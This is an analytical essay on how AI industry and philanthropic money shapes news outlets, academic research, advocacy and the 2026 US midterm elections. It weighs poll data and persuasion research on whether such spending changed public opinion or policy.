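The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024. Its senior editor for technology coverage called the agreement "a devil's bargain", and its union was "deeply troubled" by how little was revealed, according to Nieman Lab. The magazine published the editor's criticism, which is good evidence that the deal did not silence its staff. Its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, says in Depth Perception's *Running on AI* that he has no control over what the magazine publishes.

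But Thompson also hosts *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast from Atlantic Re:think, the part of the company that makes material for advertisers. The podcast's web address includes the word "sponsored". Tani (2026) reported in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that the show had caused friction at the magazine. Listeners may not know that a podcast with the Atlantic's name on it comes from the business side, which editorial independence does not cover.

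Other outlets have taken money from OpenAI and still published stories it would not have liked. Axios, which revealed the plans for Build American AI, accepted OpenAI funding in 2025 to expand its local newsrooms. The Verge's parent company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, and The Verge later published an unflattering account of OpenAI's legal demands on its critics. These examples show that a deal doesn't prevent criticism, but they can't show whether editors dropped other stories.

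### Payments to researchers

Company money in universities matters partly because people trust academics more than executives about AI, a difference Sanchis's survey found. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science departments at four leading North American universities. More than half of the faculty members whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. In 2025 OpenAI set aside $50 million in grants, computing power and access to its models for a group of 15 research institutions.

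Journals usually require authors to name their funders, but reporters seldom mention funding when they cover a paper, so people who read only the news story usually can't find out who paid for the research. Free computing power and early access to a model can be as valuable as a grant, and researchers may be less careful to disclose them.

Industry funding has not kept unflattering results out of print. Stanford's AI Index, which Google and OpenAI help to fund, published the finding about misread clocks. Funders may have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over which results they publish. Testing a new model for a company is much easier than studying a harm the company would rather not discuss, especially if the study needs the company's data.

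The clearest evidence of interference concerns AI companies' own researchers. In December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected and lost her job, though Google said she had resigned. Later that month Reuters reported that Google managers had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in other papers.

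In December 2025, WIRED reported that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI disputed this. The Google case is well documented and concerns what the public could learn about AI. The dispute made the paper famous, which was presumably the opposite of what Google wanted.

### Who pays the critics

Most of the money for AI safety research and campaigning comes from philanthropists. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of the campaign against reckless AI development therefore depends on a technology fortune and a donor who has invested in an AI company. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, so this money is easier to trace than Build American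 AI's funding.

Other money on the critics' side is as hidden as the industry's. Public First, a group set up to oppose Leading the Future, planned to raise at least $50 million and does not have to disclose its donors. One known donor is Anthropic, which gave it $20 million, according to Pixel Envy, so an AI company was paying for political messages in favour of regulating AI. Anthropic may believe in the cause, but it could also gain from rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

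The Midas Project does not accept contributions from the companies it monitors or from their leaders. That policy would rule out money from Musk, who runs an AI company, but OpenAI, which he was suing, suspected that the group was a front for him. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyers demanded the names of all the group's funders, with dates and amounts. Still, OpenAI was asking the same question that the Midas Project asks about the influencers. A small non-profit has a stronger claim to privacy than a marketing firm, since donors who fear a powerful company may stop giving, but to judge an investigation, readers still need to know who paid for it.

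Philanthropists also pay for journalism about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received Open Philanthropy money, pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms. Editors at those newsrooms decide what to publish. The usual rule in donor-funded journalism, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, is that donors should not even see drafts before publication.

That rule stops a donor from changing a story but not from influencing which subjects reporters cover. GIJN also notes that researchers have found that foundation money inadvertently shapes the boundaries of international non-profit journalism. If a foundation pays for ten reporters to cover AI and none to cover water companies, readers will see more stories about AI, even if the foundation never speaks to an editor. McCombs and Shaw's work suggests that AI may then seem more important to them.

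## Does concentrated money change what people think?

Wealthy donors can pay to spread a message without changing what people believe. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are an unusually well-documented test of their influence. AI companies and investors spent more on them than on any earlier election, and super PACs must report their spending, so it can be compared with the results. But voters were choosing between candidates, so the results are weak evidence of what they think AI can do.

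### Two networks

Leading the Future raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the group millions on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Such a condition restricts a group less than it seems to, because a gift that covers salaries and research frees other donors' money for adverts.

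Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future's donors paid for an advert in Utah in which one arm praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and for another in Texas in which a different arm called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, $50.2 million of it to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. That was only about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races reported in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). Most voters probably saw few adverts paid for with AI money, though voters in one Manhattan district saw a great many.

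### The race for New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future paid for adverts against him and Public First paid for adverts supporting him. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, and $21.3 million of that (42%) went on his race. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives slightly higher figures for the race, with more than $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total, which made it the most expensive House primary of the election.

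Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, who finished second in June to Micah Lasher, the winner with 39% of the vote. Lasher also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Some people think the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

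Both men have an interest in this explanation, and it leaves out the $15 million of friendly adverts, which could also have raised the profile of a little-known candidate. Leading the Future could equally claim that its attacks lost Bores the few thousand votes he needed. Nobody can settle this, because there is no comparable race without the money.

### Why a win rate proves little

Super PACs often advertise their win rates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for the AI groups, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A group could achieve a similar win rate by giving small sums to politicians who were certain to win anyway.

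Competitive races are better evidence, though still weak. The table shows six in which AI groups spent money, with figures from Sataua and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Vote shares are from the morning after the election.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
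| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary from Leading the Future | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
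| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Most of the Republicans lost, regardless of which network supported them. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so a Republican in a close race was likely to lose with or without AI money. Without the $4.8 million spent on her, Graham might have lost by more than 4.4 points. She might also have lost by less, because her opponent used the spending against her by calling her "Data Center Darline".

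The public was angry about data centres, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Adverts that left AI out

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that adverts from both networks often did not mention AI at all. An advert that praised a candidate for standing up to Trump without mentioning AI, for example, could hardly have changed what viewers believed about AI.

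One exception was in Kansas, where the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advert that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". Its candidate lost too, but the group had spent very little there.

The networks also spent little where they might have changed a result. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, when Leading the Future had $34 million in hand. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and talk of job losses. If he is right, the industry spent little on these races because it was unpopular.

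Another explanation is that the groups were paying for influence over politicians. The crypto industry built up a very large fund, used part of it to punish a few opponents and gave the rest to likely allies in both parties. A member of Congress who has watched a colleague lose may then think twice about a bill, even if no voter has changed their mind about crypto. White counted 105 contests in which crypto and AI groups spent money although the outcome was never in doubt, compared with 44 competitive ones. She interprets the spending in safe contests as a way to buy or reward loyalty.

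### Opinion over the same years

In 2021, 37% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the figure was 52% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

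Other polls found a similar general mood. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys that asked different questions, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

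In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all of the increase therefore came in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, when AI was suddenly in the news every day. Concern then held steady while the share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to half in 2026. These results don't fit Tangermann's description of concern as "skyrocketing" or the conclusion that people trust AI less the more they see of it.

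Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025, two years after concern jumped, so its money can't have caused the rise. Concern has stayed flat since 2023, which gives no sign that the campaign money, or the much larger sums companies spent on ordinary advertising, reassured people.

### What a falling poll can't show

The polls don't show that the industry's heavy spending failed to persuade people, because they measure what people thought after the spending and not what they would have thought without it. Suppose that 60% of Americans would have been worried about AI in 2026 if companies had kept quiet, and that advertising brought the figure down to 52%. Pew would have recorded 52%, but it would have recorded the same figure if the adverts had had no effect, or if they had raised the figure from 45%.

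Spending also tends to rise when an industry is in trouble. A company that expects hostile laws will advertise most when the public is already hostile, so heavy advertising can coincide with negative opinion without having caused it.

Pew also asked about attitudes, so its figures would miss a message that made people think AI more capable while frightening them.

The industry also sent conflicting messages. Leading the Future and Public First paid to promote opposing positions on regulation, and executives promised cures for diseases in the same interviews where they warned of mass unemployment. Opposing messages can each change people's opinions and still leave average opinion unchanged.

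### How far campaigns move voters

Randomised experiments avoid these problems. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments on political campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In a typical experiment, a campaign visited, phoned or wrote to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later asked both those voters and voters it had not contacted whom they supported. The average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Contact made long before election day sometimes persuaded voters at first, but the effect faded.

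Adverts also change opinions very little. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. On average, an advert moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Attack adverts and positive ones had similarly small effects.

These results fit the failure of the AI groups' spending in November, but they don't apply equally to every kind of vote. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. The Bores race was a primary, so the adverts had a better chance of working. Wealthy people may defend their interests most successfully in ballot measures. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that candidates backed by billionaires lost widely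 in November, but a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the day after the election.

Most of the experiments also measured a single contact rather than years of hearing one point of view.

### Owners of news outlets

Research on media ownership comes closer to measuring that kind of exposure. Fox News started in 1996, and by 2000 about 20% of US towns had it on cable. Which towns had it had little to do with how they already voted, so Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan were able to compare 9,256 towns with and without the channel in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News. Only some people in those towns watched, so the effect on viewers must have been larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending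 on how they defined a viewer.

Half a point is small, but the 2000 election came down to 537 votes in Florida.

Kalla and Broockman later tested how a news channel affects what its viewers believe. In September 2020 they paid randomly chosen regular viewers of Fox News $15 an hour to watch CNN for a month instead. These viewers learned facts that Fox had covered less, and some of their opinions changed. They also became more likely to agree that Fox would not discuss it if Donald Trump did something bad. Most of the changes faded after the payments stopped and people went back to Fox, so an owner who wants to keep influencing viewers has to keep them watching.

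Fox was conservative from the start, so this evidence doesn't show that an owner changes what an outlet broadcasts. In 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, known for its conservative politics, bought a number of local television stations. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) compares their transcripts from before and after the purchase with those of rival stations in the same cities. Sinclair's new stations increased their coverage of national politics by about a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics, and their language moved to the right. Their audiences shrank slightly, which suggests that the new owner was responsible for the change rather than viewers' tastes.

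The same method would suit the recent purchases of CNN, CBS and TBPN, but researchers would have to measure something subtler than party politics, such as how often a programme repeats a company's forecast without a sceptical reply.

### Unequal voice

Campaigners against money in politics object to more than adverts winning votes. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that an industry that uses its wealth to dominate the debate about its own regulation drowns out ordinary people's views. It puts the AI industry's giving to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms at more than $180 million.

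Voices are clearly unequal. According to Semblen, the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave at least $1.03 billion, equal to more than a quarter of all outside spending on congressional races. Money also helps people to be heard in private. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random subset of the offices about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office had been told.

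"Drowned out" overstates this evidence. Campaign Legal Center itself cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, and opponents of data centres won almost every ballot measure in November. People with very little money were heard on that subject, but they had the advantage that anyone can see a data centre and read their electricity bill. Most AI questions, such as how companies should test unreleased models, don't affect people as visibly.

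### Control of the agenda

Wealth may have more influence over which issues get attention than over people's opinions on them. A donor who leaves AI out of an advert helps keep it from becoming an election issue, and Sinclair's purchases show that a new owner can change which subjects a newsroom covers.

Agenda control can also work by discouraging people from raising a subject. Before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported Bores's warning that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate AI. His warning is plausible but very hard to check, because there is no record of a bill that a politician was deterred from writing.

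The attack had the opposite effect in his own race, turning a Manhattan contest into a national story about AI regulation. The other leading candidate ran on the same issue. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to mount such an attack again, according to an article republished by Encode AI. Opponents of regulation may have learned to spend more quietly, which would make their influence harder to study.

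### Distrust of everyone

Hidden sponsorship could also make people suspicious of honest sources. Someone who finds out that some influencers took undisclosed money for posts about AI may start to doubt those who didn't.

Distrust is common. In Pew's February 2026 survey, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. But these questions were about competence and conduct, not whose statements people believe. Views of the government also depend on who runs it. In a Pew survey from March 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the country's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats.

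Respondents to Sanchis's survey trusted academics more than chief executives. This is better explained by distrust of people who profit than by a general loss of trust. No study has tested whether learning about hidden payments changes how much people believe other sources on AI.

### Policy and majority opinion

The most serious charge is that governments follow the wishes of the rich when these differ from what most people want. The source usually cited is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002. Gilens and Page compared whether the government adopted each change within four years with its support among people with average incomes, its support among the richest tenth, and the positions of major interest groups.

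Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a policy change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. After they accounted for the views of the affluent and interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

Critics have found weaknesses in Gilens and Page's 2014 study of who influences US policy. The preferences of affluent and average Americans correlated at 0.78, so their influence is hard to separate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, affluent Americans got their way 53% of the time and average Americans 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) noted that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and used simulations to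 show that its method could miss real influence by average citizens.

Gilens replies that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no influence of their own. He calls this "democracy by coincidence". That is a fair point about power, but this overlap also makes the practical difference smaller than the famous result suggests. The "affluent" in Gilens and Page's study were people at the 90th percentile of income, roughly $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. Many were successful dentists and engineers. The study can't show the influence of a couple that gives $25 million to a super PAC.

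At first glance, AI policy seems like a clear example of the problem. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no major law on the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

However, the absence of a federal law on advanced AI is weak evidence about the influence of money. Only about one in fifty bills introduced in Congress becomes law, and popular bills often fail. Congress had not regulated advanced AI before Leading the Future existed either. The industry's largest network also wanted a federal law, one that would override state laws, but had failed to get it. Meanwhile, the RAISE Act remained law in New York. Leading the Future had spent $8 million punishing one of the act's sponsors for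 supporting it.

A proper test would compare how members of Congress vote. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 such studies on many subjects. In three-quarters of the tests, campaign contributions had either no statistically significant effect on votes or an effect in the opposite of the expected direction. Those were mostly donations made directly to candidates, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars, so the findings may not apply well to super PACs. The members elected in November take office in January 2027, and their votes on AI will be the first that researchers can compare with the $79 million.
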